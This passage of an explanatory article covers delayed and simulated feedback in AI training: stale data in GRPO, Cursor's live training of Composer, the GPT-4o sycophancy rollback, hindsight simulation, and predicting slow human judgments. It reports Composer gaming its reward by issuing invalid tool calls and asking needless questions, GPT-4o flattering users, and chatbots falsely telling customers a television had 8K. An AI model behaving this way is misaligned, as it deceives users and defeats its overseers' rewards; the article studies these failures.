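The correction, M2PO, applies one limit to the whole batch of tokens. For each token that clipping might affect, it squares the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old. It then removes the tokens with the largest values until the average of the rest is at most 0.04. If all the ratios were equal, each could reach about 1.22. But a token whose probability has doubled can stay if most of the others have barely changed, because the average remains low. On the largest model, M2PO removed 0.06% of tokens, while GRPO clipped 1.22%.

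| Model | GRPO, fresh answers | GRPO, 256 updates old | M2PO, 256 updates old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Base-1.7B | 33.0% | 30.4% | 36.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.2% | 22.5% | 25.3% |
| Qwen3-Base-4B | 50.7% | 40.1% | 51.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.3% | 45.7% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-Base-8B | 53.6% | 46.7% | 55.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.6% | 47.0% | 52.6% |

These are average scores on eight mathematics benchmarks. Zheng and colleagues tested each model every 50 steps and reported its best average on those same benchmarks, which somewhat inflates every method's score. Even so, M2PO recovered all of the loss on five models and nearly all of it on the sixth.

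*How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) traces the collapse to low-scoring answers containing tokens that the current model has become unlikely to write. Lowering those tokens' probabilities further destabilizes training, and most of the damage comes from the text after such a token. *BAPO* (2025) reports that staler data also makes a model's answers lose variety faster, so the model explores fewer alternatives.

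The size of each update matters as well as the number of updates. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, trained two small Llama models on mathematics using GRPO with no extra correction for staleness. One copy of the model wrote answers while another learned from them, and the writer received the learner's weights every S updates. In the main experiment, training was stable when the product of S and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶, and collapsed when it was 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more. Doubling S therefore requires roughly halving the learning rate.

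A lower learning rate may only postpone the collapse. With S at 32, training collapsed after 32 updates at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and after 320 updates at 10⁻⁷. At 8 × 10⁻⁸, the larger model was still stable after about 1,400 updates. Some of the runs that collapsed had improved at first, so early gains don't prove that a run is stable.

These limits depend on the model and the training settings. In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, plain GRPO remained stable, though less accurate, with data 256 updates old, while some of Song and colleagues' runs collapsed with an interval of eight. Song and colleagues' rule can still give a rough estimate for a one-year delay. At one update an hour, S would be about 8,800, and the learning rate would have to be around 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, about 3,400 times lower than the highest rate they tried. A model would learn very little at that rate. M2PO might allow a higher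 one, but none of these studies tested a lag anywhere near that long.

### Two ways to avoid a bad verdict

Live training soon taught Composer two ways to avoid low rewards. Both arose from how Cursor counted answers for which it had no verdict.

The first involved tool calls, the commands that Composer issues to read a file or run a program. If a call was invalid, Cursor discarded the whole example from its training data. Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those attempts could never receive a negative reward.

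Discarding broken calls from training can make them more common, as an invented example shows. Suppose a successful task gets a reward of 1, a failed one gets 0, and the baseline is the average over all tasks, 0.7. On a hard task with a 20% chance of success, genuine attempts average 0.2 − 0.7 = −0.5 relative to the baseline, so training makes them less likely. Broken calls are discarded and get no such penalty, so they become more likely, because the probabilities of all responses must add up to one. On an easy task with a 90% chance of success, genuine attempts average +0.2, and broken calls become rarer. Training would therefore produce broken calls mainly on hard tasks, as it did with Composer.

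Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and counting them as negative examples. In the invented case, a broken call would then get −0.7, which is worse than trying and probably failing.

The forecasting system in *FutureWorld* also discards cases without a verdict, but a forecaster cannot influence whether an official statistic comes out on time, whereas Composer could control whether it received a verdict.

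In the second case, Composer learned to ask the user a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it got no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor does want questions when a request is ambiguous, but Jackson and colleagues say that a quirk in the reward kept the incentive to ask from ever reversing. Without a correction, the share of responses containing edits would have fallen steeply.

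They don't give the formula, but a simple one would have the same flaw. Suppose an edit earns +1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user undoes it, while a question earns 0. An edit with a 40% chance of being kept then earns −0.2 on average, so asking scores higher. If the user's answer leaves the edit just as risky, asking again also scores higher, and a tenth question earns the same 0 as the first. The zero was meant as "no verdict yet", but in training it counted as a better result than an average risky edit.

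Cursor noticed the falling edit rate through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilize it. Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes gaming more likely, because a model can exploit any weakness in how the company collects data and calculates rewards, but also harder to sustain, because real users complain when they don't get their work done. They treat each attempt at gaming as a bug report. That is reasonable for failures users notice, such as an agent that keeps asking questions, but it protects much less against code that works today and breaks in three months.

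### What users find out later

Several research teams have followed AI-written code after developers merged it into a project's main version. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked 648,959 lines written by people and AI agents in 215 open-source projects for at least five months. It treated lines still unchanged at the end as censored, as advertisers do with clicks that haven't yet led to a purchase. Developers did not modify the agents' lines sooner than human ones. Among the lines they modified, the median time to the first change was about 40 days, so a reward based on the first hour would miss nearly all of these changes.

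Only 35.6% of the commits, or recorded sets of changes, that modified agents' code were bug fixes. Others added features or adapted the code to new environments, so most changes aren't evidence of bad code. A developer who penalized a model whenever someone changed its code would penalize it for working on projects that were still growing.

In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) studied why developers changed code in 182 projects over about a year. Overall, developers changed agents' code at about the same rate as human code, but they made corrective changes, mostly bug fixes, to agents' code at a 49% higher rate. After 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of human lines. Developers reverted agents' code at an estimated 42% higher rate, but the margin of error ran from 43% lower to 254% higher, so it is unclear whether the revert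 rates really differed.

The evidence on bug fixes is also less secure than it looks. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, analysed the survival of merged code in 88 ways and applied the methods of five other studies to their own data. They too found no significant difference in how soon developers changed code written by agents and by humans within the same project. But whether agents' code needed more corrective work depended on how they identified bug fixes. Rules based on keywords in commit messages agreed poorly with human judgments, while language models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. Xia and Miller used rules first and a language model for unclear cases, and their labels closely matched those one author gave to a sample of 100 commits.

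The November analysis also shows how easily late verdicts can be overcounted. One commit may reformat thousands of lines. When the analysis treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects showed that developers changed code from Devin, an agent that works with little supervision, sooner than human code. When it allowed for lines in the same project changing together, only three did. If Cursor trained on such records, a single clean-up could likewise produce thousands of penalties.

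None of this research tests whether Cursor's live training improved or worsened code in the long run. Rahman and colleagues followed lines of code from 1,470 agent contributions, only 44 of which were Cursor's. The studies do show that much of the relevant evidence arrives weeks or months after Composer's reward.

Cursor could wait for some of this delayed feedback. If it made just one update per five-hour cycle, the 256-update lag that M2PO tolerated would last 53 days, longer than the median time to a first change. The larger obstacles would be noise and deciding which later changes resulted from the model's mistakes.

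In *Will It Survive?*, a file's size and recent history were better than the code itself at predicting whether developers would later modify an agent's code. Given one file that developers later changed and one that they didn't, a predictor using size and history ranked the changed file as riskier 78% of the time, compared with 70% for a predictor using the code. If the better predictor were used to reward a model before late problems appeared, the reward would mostly reflect where the model was working, and could teach it to put new code in small files with little recent activity, whether or not the code belonged there.

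### Longer tasks and text hints

Jackson and colleagues expect Composer's feedback to become slower as agents take on longer tasks in the background, where they may return to the user only every few hours or less often. Cursor would get fewer verdicts, but it expects them to be clearer because the user would judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. Whether fewer, clearer verdicts are better depends partly on how carefully people check the work. Smith describes verification as the emerging bottleneck in software development with agents, and Xia and Miller found that agents' code needed relatively more later maintenance in projects that merged more changes without review.

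Judging whole tasks gives clearer verdicts but also makes credit assignment harder. Composer 2 summarizes its own work when a task becomes too long for its context window. Its training then applies the final reward to every token in the chain of work and summaries, whether that token was part of a good summary or a mistake.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a more precise method. Suppose Composer calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets a "Tool not found" error, then makes hundreds of valid calls and completes the task. The mistake hardly affects the final reward. Cursor therefore inserts a short hint just before the error, such as a reminder of the available tools. With the hint, the same model gives the wrong tool a lower probability and a valid one a higher one.

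Cursor then removes the hint and trains the model so that its probabilities for that turn move towards the ones it produced with the hint. If the wrong tool had a 30% chance without the hint and 1% with it, training would push the 30% down towards 1%. The rest of the task still gets its usual reward. Unlike resets, this doesn't require the model to retry the task from that point, so nobody has to restore the files or wait for another result.

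Cursor used hints for coding style and communication as well as tool errors, but it has not published a comparison of Composer 2.5 trained with and without the hints. The method depends on something recognizing the mistake and describing a better action. This is easy when the model calls a missing tool, because the error message appears immediately. If an edit made in March causes a bug that surfaces in October, Cursor could write a hint for that edit only after someone had found the bug and traced it back.

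## Showing evaluators simulated consequences before they rate an answer

A coding assistant gets its verdict within an hour, while a general chatbot can get one within seconds, when the user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025 OpenAI gave those clicks more influence over ChatGPT's training and had to withdraw the resulting model within days.

### Thumbs-up clicks and GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see the problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

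OpenAI explained the episode twice. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted on 29 April, it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. On 2 May, it described the training. OpenAI combines several reward signals, for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

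A small change in weights can be enough to do this. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.1 lower than a frank one on the primary signal and 0.5 higher on clicks. If clicks make up 10% of the reward, flattery loses by 0.04. If they make up 20%, it wins by 0.02, and training starts to push the other way. (These numbers are invented, as OpenAI has not published its weights.)

OpenAI's tests did not stop the release. Automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. A small A/B test also looked good, but such tests rely partly on thumbs-up clicks, so they favoured the same quality as the new reward. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

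Several changes went into the update at once, so it is unclear how much of the damage the clicks caused. Other evidence suggests that people rate some harmful answers highly. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated. Conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a delusion or making personal decisions for the user, got thumbs-up more often than average. Stanford (2026) describes an experiment in which people preferred agreeable chatbots even though these chatbots left them more convinced that they were right and less empathetic. Ratings may also be a poor measure of how useful a model was. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), whether a model met people's expectations predicted how their impression of it changed, but how well they did a task with its help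 did not.

After the April episode, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That August, it wrote in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it was improving how it measured long-term usefulness, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". None of the three posts explains how OpenAI would turn this into a reward. OpenAI does track whether people come back each day, week or month, but they may also do so because the chatbot flatters them.

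### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (*RLHS*), which simulates the consequences of a chatbot's advice instead of waiting for them. After the chatbot gives its advice, a language model simulates what the user does next and how it turns out. The evaluator rates the advice only after seeing this outcome. An early workshop version of the paper attributed the benefit to "simply delaying human feedback". The method is unrelated to Hindsight Credit Assignment, which uses results to estimate how likely an earlier action was. The paper appeared in the Findings of ACL, a language-technology conference, in July 2026.

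They argue that someone who rates advice on the spot has to predict how it will turn out, and that the advice itself can distort this prediction. Let s be the state of the world when the conversation ends, including the true features of every product on sale. Let z be the user's state of mind at that point. U(s, z) is the total utility the user can expect over the next N steps if the world is in state s and they act on z, with later rewards discounted. The two values are then

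foresight value = average of U(s, z), with s drawn from the user's beliefs b(s | z)

hindsight value = average of U(s, z), with s drawn from the world model P(s | w)

The world model simulates outcomes from the information w. The developer leaves the conversation out of w.

The user's state of mind affects the foresight value through both what the user does and what the user expects. A chatbot can therefore increase it by improving the user's decision or by giving the user false hopes. The user's state of mind affects the hindsight value only through what the user does, so false hopes matter there only if they change the user's actions.

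One of the paper's examples is a customer who needs a television with 8K resolution and wants the cheapest one that has it. The customer sees three options labelled A, B and C. The chatbot can also see this information:

| Option | Price | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1,860 | 8K |
| B | $1,010 | Not specified |
| C | $1,438 | 8K |

A chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the customer that B had 8K resolution and was the cheapest, and the customer bought B. A chatbot trained with simulated outcomes recommended C, which the customer bought.

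Liang and colleagues measure the true utility of such decisions. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best choice scores 1. Suppose the false answer leaves the customer 95% sure that B has 8K, while the world model's estimate is 20%. Buying B then has a foresight value of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 and a hindsight value of 0.20 − 0.80 = −0.60. If a more confident answer makes the customer 99% sure, the foresight value rises to 0.98 and the hindsight value stays at −0.60. Buying C has a hindsight value of about 0.94, which is below 1 because B is cheaper and might also have 8K.

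The training data comes from a simulated customer who visits two shops with the same products, talks to each shop's chatbot and decides what to buy. Suppose one chatbot recommends B and the other C. Judging by the conversations alone, the customer will probably prefer the shop that recommended B, which seems to offer the same resolution for $428 less. If the customer then learns from the simulation that B lacks 8K, they will probably prefer the other shop. That second preference becomes one training comparison.

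This is why Liang and colleagues expect even an inaccurate world model to help. Its prediction about B may be wrong, but the error is the same whatever the chatbot tells the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by distorting the customer's expectations.

They also proved that seeing more of the future makes comparisons more reliable. If the evaluator sees N steps of the outcome, the part they miss can shift the comparison by at most

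γ^(N+1) × (highest reward − lowest reward) / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. With daily rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is 99 for an evaluator who sees none of the outcome, 36 after 100 days and 0.65 after 500. The proof assumes that the evaluator sees what really happens, so it gives no guarantee about a simulator that gets the outcome wrong.

### Tests on simulated and real customers

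The experiments covered advice on shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing an online course. Each conversation offered three options, each with a price and eight features. A feature could be present, absent or unspecified, which gives 3⁸ = 6,561 possible feature combinations. Liang and colleagues generated 10,000 training comparisons for each setting. The open model Llama-3.1-70B served as the customer, the evaluator and the world model, and the chatbots were two much smaller Llama models. Generating a full set of comparisons took more than two days of computing, which is slow for a training run but much faster than following real customers.

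In the main version, the evaluator learns only limited information about the outcome, such as whether the product they bought meets their requirement. These are the shopping results for the smaller chatbot, Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction on a scale from −1 to 1:

| What the evaluator saw before rating | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Outcome simulated by Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
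| Outcome simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

No purchase can score below −1, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that lacked the feature they needed. They were nearly as satisfied as the scale allows. Simulated outcomes made following the advice only modestly better on average than buying nothing, which would have scored 0.

These results came from PPO, which trains a reward model on the comparisons and then has the chatbot write new answers to maximize the reward model's score. When the evaluator saw only the conversation, training directly on the fixed comparisons with a method called DPO did less harm, with a true utility of −0.51. A likely reason is that PPO lets the chatbot search for new answers that exploit the reward model. When the evaluator saw simulated outcomes, both methods reached a true utility of 0.18.

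The shopping training also affected the models' honesty on other tasks. On TrustLLM, a set of tests for trustworthiness, Llama-3-8B's average accuracy on questions designed to detect made-up information was 44% before training, 43% after training on immediate ratings and 50% after training with simulated outcomes.

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people, half using each version. Each person had a requirement such as 8K resolution, questioned the chatbot, decided whether to buy and rated the service. The researchers then told buyers whether the product met the requirement, asked everyone for a second rating and let buyers return the product, counting each return as regret.

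| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A developer who had only the first ratings would have seen almost no difference between the two chatbots, and might have chosen the worse one. Customers who gave high first ratings to the chatbot trained with simulated outcomes tended to have made better purchases. Liang and colleagues found no significant relation between first ratings and purchase quality for the other chatbot.

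However, the second rating was not a delayed verdict, because the median participant finished the whole study in 4 minutes and 54 seconds, and nobody paid for a television or took one home. The study shows that people change their ratings when they learn that a chatbot misled them about one important fact, but it does not test whether simulated outcomes predict how buyers will feel after a year of ownership.

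### Where simulated consequences can mislead

Jackson and colleagues object that simulating users "unavoidably introduces modeling error", which is why Cursor trains its coding assistant on real ones. The independence argument only partly answers this objection, because it applies to simulated outcomes and not to simulated people. The simulated customer reads everything the chatbot writes before choosing a product and a favourite shop. If it accepts claims that real customers would doubt, or responds well to flattery that they would dislike, the chatbot can learn to exploit the difference. Showing the evaluator the outcome makes this harder but does not prevent it, because the evaluator still has the conversation available when judging the service.

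Liang and colleagues compared their simulated customer with people. In ten shopping scenarios, 30 people each chose between two shops, and the majority chose the same shop as the simulated customer every time. This is encouraging, but ten matches out of ten are also compatible with a true agreement rate of about 70%. The simulated customer also made the same purchasing decisions as people 95% of the time.

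Two studies show how much the choice of simulated user can matter. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) trained a small model on the satisfaction of simulated users in emotional conversations, and the model became more likely to endorse users who were at fault in a dispute. The effect depended on the simulated users giving extra reward to replies that validation-seekers prefer. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) compared training on whole simulated conversations with training on single replies to real ones. Only training with a sufficiently human-like simulator consistently matched or beat training on the real conversations.

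The simulator's errors about the world can cause harm even when they don't depend on the conversation. In the television example, suppose the simulator wrongly puts the chance that B has 8K at 95%. Buying B then has a hindsight value of 0.90, compared with 0.72 for C. Training will reward any answer that persuades the customer to buy B, including a false assurance that it has 8K. Because these errors don't depend on the conversation, the chatbot isn't rewarded just for making the customer confident, but it is still rewarded for deception that leads to a purchase the simulator wrongly favours.

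The simulator had few chances to make this mistake in the shopping tests. The outcome was whether a product had a particular feature, and a table of true product details already contained the answer unless the feature was unspecified. This may explain why the chatbot's own small model worked nearly as well as one ten times its size.

No such table exists for the car chatbot. A simulator could, in principle, show a year with the hatchback and a year with the saloon for the same driver, which no real buyer's records can do. But it would need data about repairs, and if that data came from the service records in the earlier example, its results would favour the hatchback only because gentle drivers tended to buy hatchbacks.

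Random errors become a problem when there are many options. Suppose 20 cars cost the same to run, and the simulator's estimate of each one's yearly bills is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of $300. The car that looks cheapest to run will, on average, seem about $560 a year cheaper than it is. Training will steer buyers towards that car because of the simulator's error.

An outcome can also be accurate but incomplete. Liang and colleagues report a case in which a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot said that only the $950 one did. The customer bought it and got adjustable racks, so the outcome did not reveal the chatbot's error. Liang and colleagues also tested giving the evaluator full information. This would reveal the cheaper dishwasher, but it requires the simulator to know about every option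 the customer turned down.

### Longer chains of consequences

Buying a television involves one decision and one consequence. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a world model may not be enough when cause and effect span several stages, and they suggest simulations that adapt as events unfold.

Bansal and colleagues studied a longer chain of consequences in the simulated produce wholesaler. They found that training a model on daily stock targets for single products raised its daily scores but lowered its profit over the 90-day quarter. They then trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, by having it continue running the business from mornings saved in earlier runs. On an unfamiliar business with the same instructions, the trained model abandoned its commitments to protect customers from short deliveries 1.0 times per quarter, compared with 5.8 before training. The share of quarters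 with losses above $10,000 fell from 25% to 8%.

The improvement in profit was much less certain, at $1,489 with a standard error of $1,133, and the final system still lost an average of $4,495 per quarter. The model bought too little stock early on, so it had to rely on expensive emergency supplies to keep its promises to customers. An evaluator who saw only that customers had received their deliveries would have missed this cost, just as the dishwasher buyer missed the cheaper dishwasher.

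Researchers have simulated much longer periods to test financial advice. MIT Sloan describes a study in which 1,000 adults wrote requests for advice on spending and investing. The researchers simulated people who repeatedly asked an AI model such questions from age 22 to 89 and followed its answers. The simulation relied on an economic model of how incomes, jobs, investments and taxes usually change over a lifetime, which also gave the researchers a standard for good decisions. They used the simulation to evaluate advice, not to train a model. The reliability of its results would depend on how accurate its economic assumptions were.

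Other recent work has improved the simulated user without simulating what happens after the conversation. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) rewards a chatbot with the simulated user's average rating over the turns of a conversation. Chatbots trained this way met more of the requirements on task checklists.

### Ratings after real consequences

Some studies have gone back to real users later. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) asked people to rate a chatbot's answers immediately and again an average of 44 hours later. Some changed their ratings after running the code it had written or trying its suggestions. Others changed theirs after a related conversation, a message from a colleague or advice from another chatbot. A later rating therefore reflects more than the outcome of the advice, though these other influences may also be informative.

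In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 people in Britain to 20-minute conversations with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. More than 60% did so even when the stakes were high. But their well-being was no better than the control group's.

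This result shows how simulating the consequences of personal advice could mislead evaluators. If a world model had shown people following the advice and feeling better than they would have after a chat about hobbies, it would have been wrong on average. The trial compared whole groups, so its results don't show which individual answers helped or harmed people, and training would require that information.

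Short-term and long-term effects also differed in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). Users' mood was 2.5 percentage points better with a chatbot that sought a relationship with them than with one that avoided doing so. The effect faded over repeated sessions, and after a month there was no benefit to well-being.

None of these studies used the later ratings or outcomes to train a model. Doing so would bring back the delays and noise that simulation avoids, and some users would never report a problem. In the Claude data, conversations got far fewer thumbs-up than average when people had acted on the chatbot's advice and showed signs of regret, but more than average when people had come to believe something false because of the chatbot. Most of the people with false beliefs still held them, even after confronting supposed conspirators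 or ending relationships because of them, so they would probably have given another good rating if asked again later.

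## Predicting what a slow judgment would say from quick ones

OpenAI went wrong with GPT-4o partly because it treated quick reactions as a goal in themselves. A developer could instead treat a click as evidence about what the person would say after thinking it through. Owain Evans of the University of Oxford and Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought, a research non-profit, worked on this idea with several colleagues in 2017 and 2018.

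### Approval after five days

Evans's 2017 workshop talk, *Predicting Slow Judgment*, set the goal of having an AI system take the action that a person would approve of most after a slow judgment, such as five days of thought. The person could reason, run experiments and consult experts during that time, and would consider long-term effects and safety as well as progress on the task. This is still approval, because the person gives it before anyone sees the action's results. For the car chatbot, a mechanic might spend the five days reading the hatchback's service history and driving both cars. The mechanic could be wrong about the gearbox, but the developer would have a verdict in March instead of a year later.

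The obstacle is the amount of work slow judgments require. The web page for Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* project estimates that one such judgment might take five hours. The earlier comparison of two chatbot versions needed 3,100 verdicts, which at five hours each would take one person nearly eight years of full-time work. A developer can at least shorten the wait by hiring more people, since 100 mechanics could finish in a month.

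Evans proposed collecting a few slow judgments and many easily collected signals, such as people's quick judgments or a company's advertising revenue. An algorithm would use these signals to help predict the slow judgments, which would remain the target. Training directly on the signals would be easier and might work well at first, but Evans expected them to diverge eventually from the slow judgments, a problem called overoptimization. He also wanted the alternative to be practical, so a system trained on slow judgments should run about as fast as one trained on the easily collected signals and shouldn't take 20 times as long to train.

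He illustrated the prediction problem with a person called Alice, who gives the probability that a political statement is true and revises it as she gets more time:

| Statement | 20 seconds | 60 seconds | 320 seconds | 540 seconds | After days of research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitt Romney cut the government of Massachusetts | 50% | 40% | 20% | 25% | 0% |
| Marco Rubio skipped 18 defence votes | 50% | 55% | 55% | 90% | 100% |
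| The Keynesian response is right | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Barack Obama will enforce Sharia law | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Days of research on the last statement would waste money, because Alice's first reaction is already her final answer. For the third statement, her judgment after nine minutes of thought doesn't help predict her final answer. The algorithm therefore has to learn when to rely on a quick judgment. It can also use other people's judgments of the same statement, much as a film site predicts one customer's rating from the ratings of similar customers.

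### Puzzles and politicians' claims

The researchers tested this on two tasks. The first used Fermi puzzles, which ask people to estimate whether one quantity is smaller than another, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. Participants couldn't look anything up. The second used claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, and participants could search the web. In both tasks, each participant answered the same question several times with increasingly long time limits, giving a probability each time.

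The pilot used 500 questions per task and recruited paid workers online. On the puzzles, judgments made within 5 seconds were right 59% of the time, and those made within 320 seconds were right 79% of the time. On the political claims, accuracy rose from 56% at 20 seconds to 65% at 540 seconds. Always choosing the more common answer would have scored 51% and 52% respectively, so the quickest judgments were slightly informative and the slower ones much more so.

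With more time on the political claims, people got more answers right, but their confidence grew faster than their accuracy, so their squared error tended to rise. Even the most accurate fifth of participants stopped improving after about 200 seconds. In the pilot, for the same total amount of human time, models predicted the final labels (computed answers for the puzzles and fact-checkers' rulings for the claims) better from a mix of quick and slower judgments than from mostly the quickest ones.

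Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) recruited volunteers through social media for the main experiment in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*. They had struggled to find a payment scheme that made paid workers try hard without tempting them to look up the puzzle answers. More than 800 people gave about 18,600 judgments on puzzles and 8,000 on claims. The time limits were now 15, 75 and 255 seconds for puzzles and 30, 120 and 480 seconds for claims.

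The target also changed. The algorithms now had to predict a particular person's slow judgment, whether or not that judgment was correct. To imitate a shortage of slow judgments, the researchers hid most of them from the training data. In one version, 10% of the pairings of a person with a question kept their slow judgment, and in another only 3% did. This table gives the mean squared error on slow judgments that the algorithms had not seen:

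| Method | Puzzles, all kept | Puzzles, 10% kept | Puzzles, 3% kept | Claims, all kept | Claims, 10% kept | Claims, 3% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Neural network | 0.136 | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.131 | 0.129 |
| Standard film-rating method | 0.102 | 0.113 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.126 | 0.127 |
| Pooled regression | 0.098 | 0.107 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.126 | 0.127 |

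The pooled regression predicts a person's slow judgment from everyone's judgments of the same question and how those judgments change over time. With only 3% of the slow judgments, it kept 60% of its advantage over a constant guess on the puzzles and about 70% on the claims, though its advantage on the claims was tiny to begin with. This supports the basic idea, because quick judgments made up for much of the missing data.

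The bigger problem for training is that the best method didn't use the wording of the question or the identity of the person. It worked only because other people had already answered the same question. A chatbot keeps writing new answers, so a reward predictor has to score answers that nobody has judged.

Evans and colleagues also measured how much knowing the truth would help predict people's judgments. Predicting that everyone would give the correct answer with full confidence was far worse than guessing 50%, because people were often unsure or wrong. Predicting the average judgment for true statements and for false ones separately gave errors of 0.111 on puzzles and 0.112 on claims. This beat every method in the table on claims, so a model that could check facts would have done better there.

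### Why the project yielded little

Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was a poor test. The quick and slow judgments were too similar, partly because the slow ones took a few minutes at most and participants could stop early. The typical participant answered only five questions in each task, so an algorithm could hardly separate skill from luck. The best two-thirds of participants may have been equally skilled. Each task also had fewer than 2,500 questions, too few for the language models of the time to learn which questions people would find hard.

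Ought's *2018 07 16 progress update* (2018) was blunter, describing a large amount of labour, including about 400 hours of Stuhlmüller's time, for relatively little scientific gain. Two of the researchers tried to predict the slow judgments by hand from the same data the algorithms received. They found it very hard and did about as well as the simple models, which suggests that the data held few patterns for a better algorithm to find. Ought still considered the problem important but paused the work until it could use judgments from its Factored Cognition project, which splits hard questions into small pieces for different people to answer. Lessons from puzzles might not have carried over to the judgments Ought cared about.

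The disappointing result is weak evidence against the proposal. Evans wanted to predict five days of thought, but the experiment predicted only four to eight minutes. No one in the project trained a system to act on the predictions, which is where quick signals would cause the most trouble. Language models have since removed much of the difficulty with question wording, because they can read a new question and often work out the answer. They have also made these puzzles too easy to be a good test. A better test might use opinions that depend on the person, such as how useful a paper is for a researcher's own work. Evans and colleagues tried this, but too few volunteers took part.

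### A true reward in a few episodes

In 2016, Paul Christiano, whose writing on approval Evans drew on, had described a similar problem for systems that learn by acting. In semi-supervised reinforcement learning, a system has to do well in every episode but sees its true reward in only a small share of them. In the rest, it sees only what happened, including any fast signals. A system that ignored those episodes would learn slowly, so Christiano wanted algorithms that would use both kinds and learn almost as fast as if they saw the reward in every episode.

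He suggested treating fast signals as hints. The system might mostly follow the hints early in training, when nearly everything it tries is useless, and later shift towards the true reward. The hints would speed up the search for good actions without changing which actions count as good.

Christiano also gave a rule that keeps the cost of oversight below the cost of running the model. If the overseer is ten times as expensive as the model, the developer should consult the overseer less than a tenth as often as the model acts. Suppose the model writes an answer for one cent and an evaluation costs ten. The total cost per answer is 11 cents if the developer evaluates every answer, 2 cents if they evaluate one in ten, and 1.1 cents if they evaluate one in a hundred. Five hours of human deliberation at $50 an hour costs $250, or 25,000 times as much as the answer, so the rule would allow less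 than one such evaluation per 25,000 answers. A developer may well decide to spend more than the rule allows.

Rewards can also be scarce because the environment rarely gives them. Li, Huang and Sun (2025), in *Shaping Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*, add rewards learned from the few steps that earned one and, through semi-supervised learning, from the many that didn't. Robotics researchers have studied a harder version of Christiano's problem, in which a robot can measure its reward in some settings but never in others where it also has to work, so the developer can't evaluate a random sample of all its work.

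### Correcting the fast signal at random

When random evaluation is possible, a simple formula combines the two kinds of feedback. Let f be the fast signal for an answer, s its slow verdict and p the chance that the developer obtains the slow verdict. The reward is

f + (s − f) / p if the developer obtains the slow verdict, and f if not

The correction (s − f) / p occurs with probability p, so on average it contributes p × (s − f) / p, which is s − f. Adding this to f gives s, so the reward is right on average however inaccurate the fast signal is.

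Suppose the fast signal is 0.8, the slow verdict would be 0.3, and the developer checks one answer in ten. An unchecked answer gets a reward of 0.8, and a checked one gets 0.8 + (0.3 − 0.8) / 0.1, or −4.2. The average is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−4.2) = 0.3, which equals the slow verdict. With a baseline of 0.5, nine updates in ten push the model towards the answer by 0.3 each, and the tenth pushes it away by 4.7. The average push is −0.2, the same as if every answer had received its slow verdict.

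The price is noise. For a given answer, the variance of the reward is

(s − f)² × (1 − p) / p

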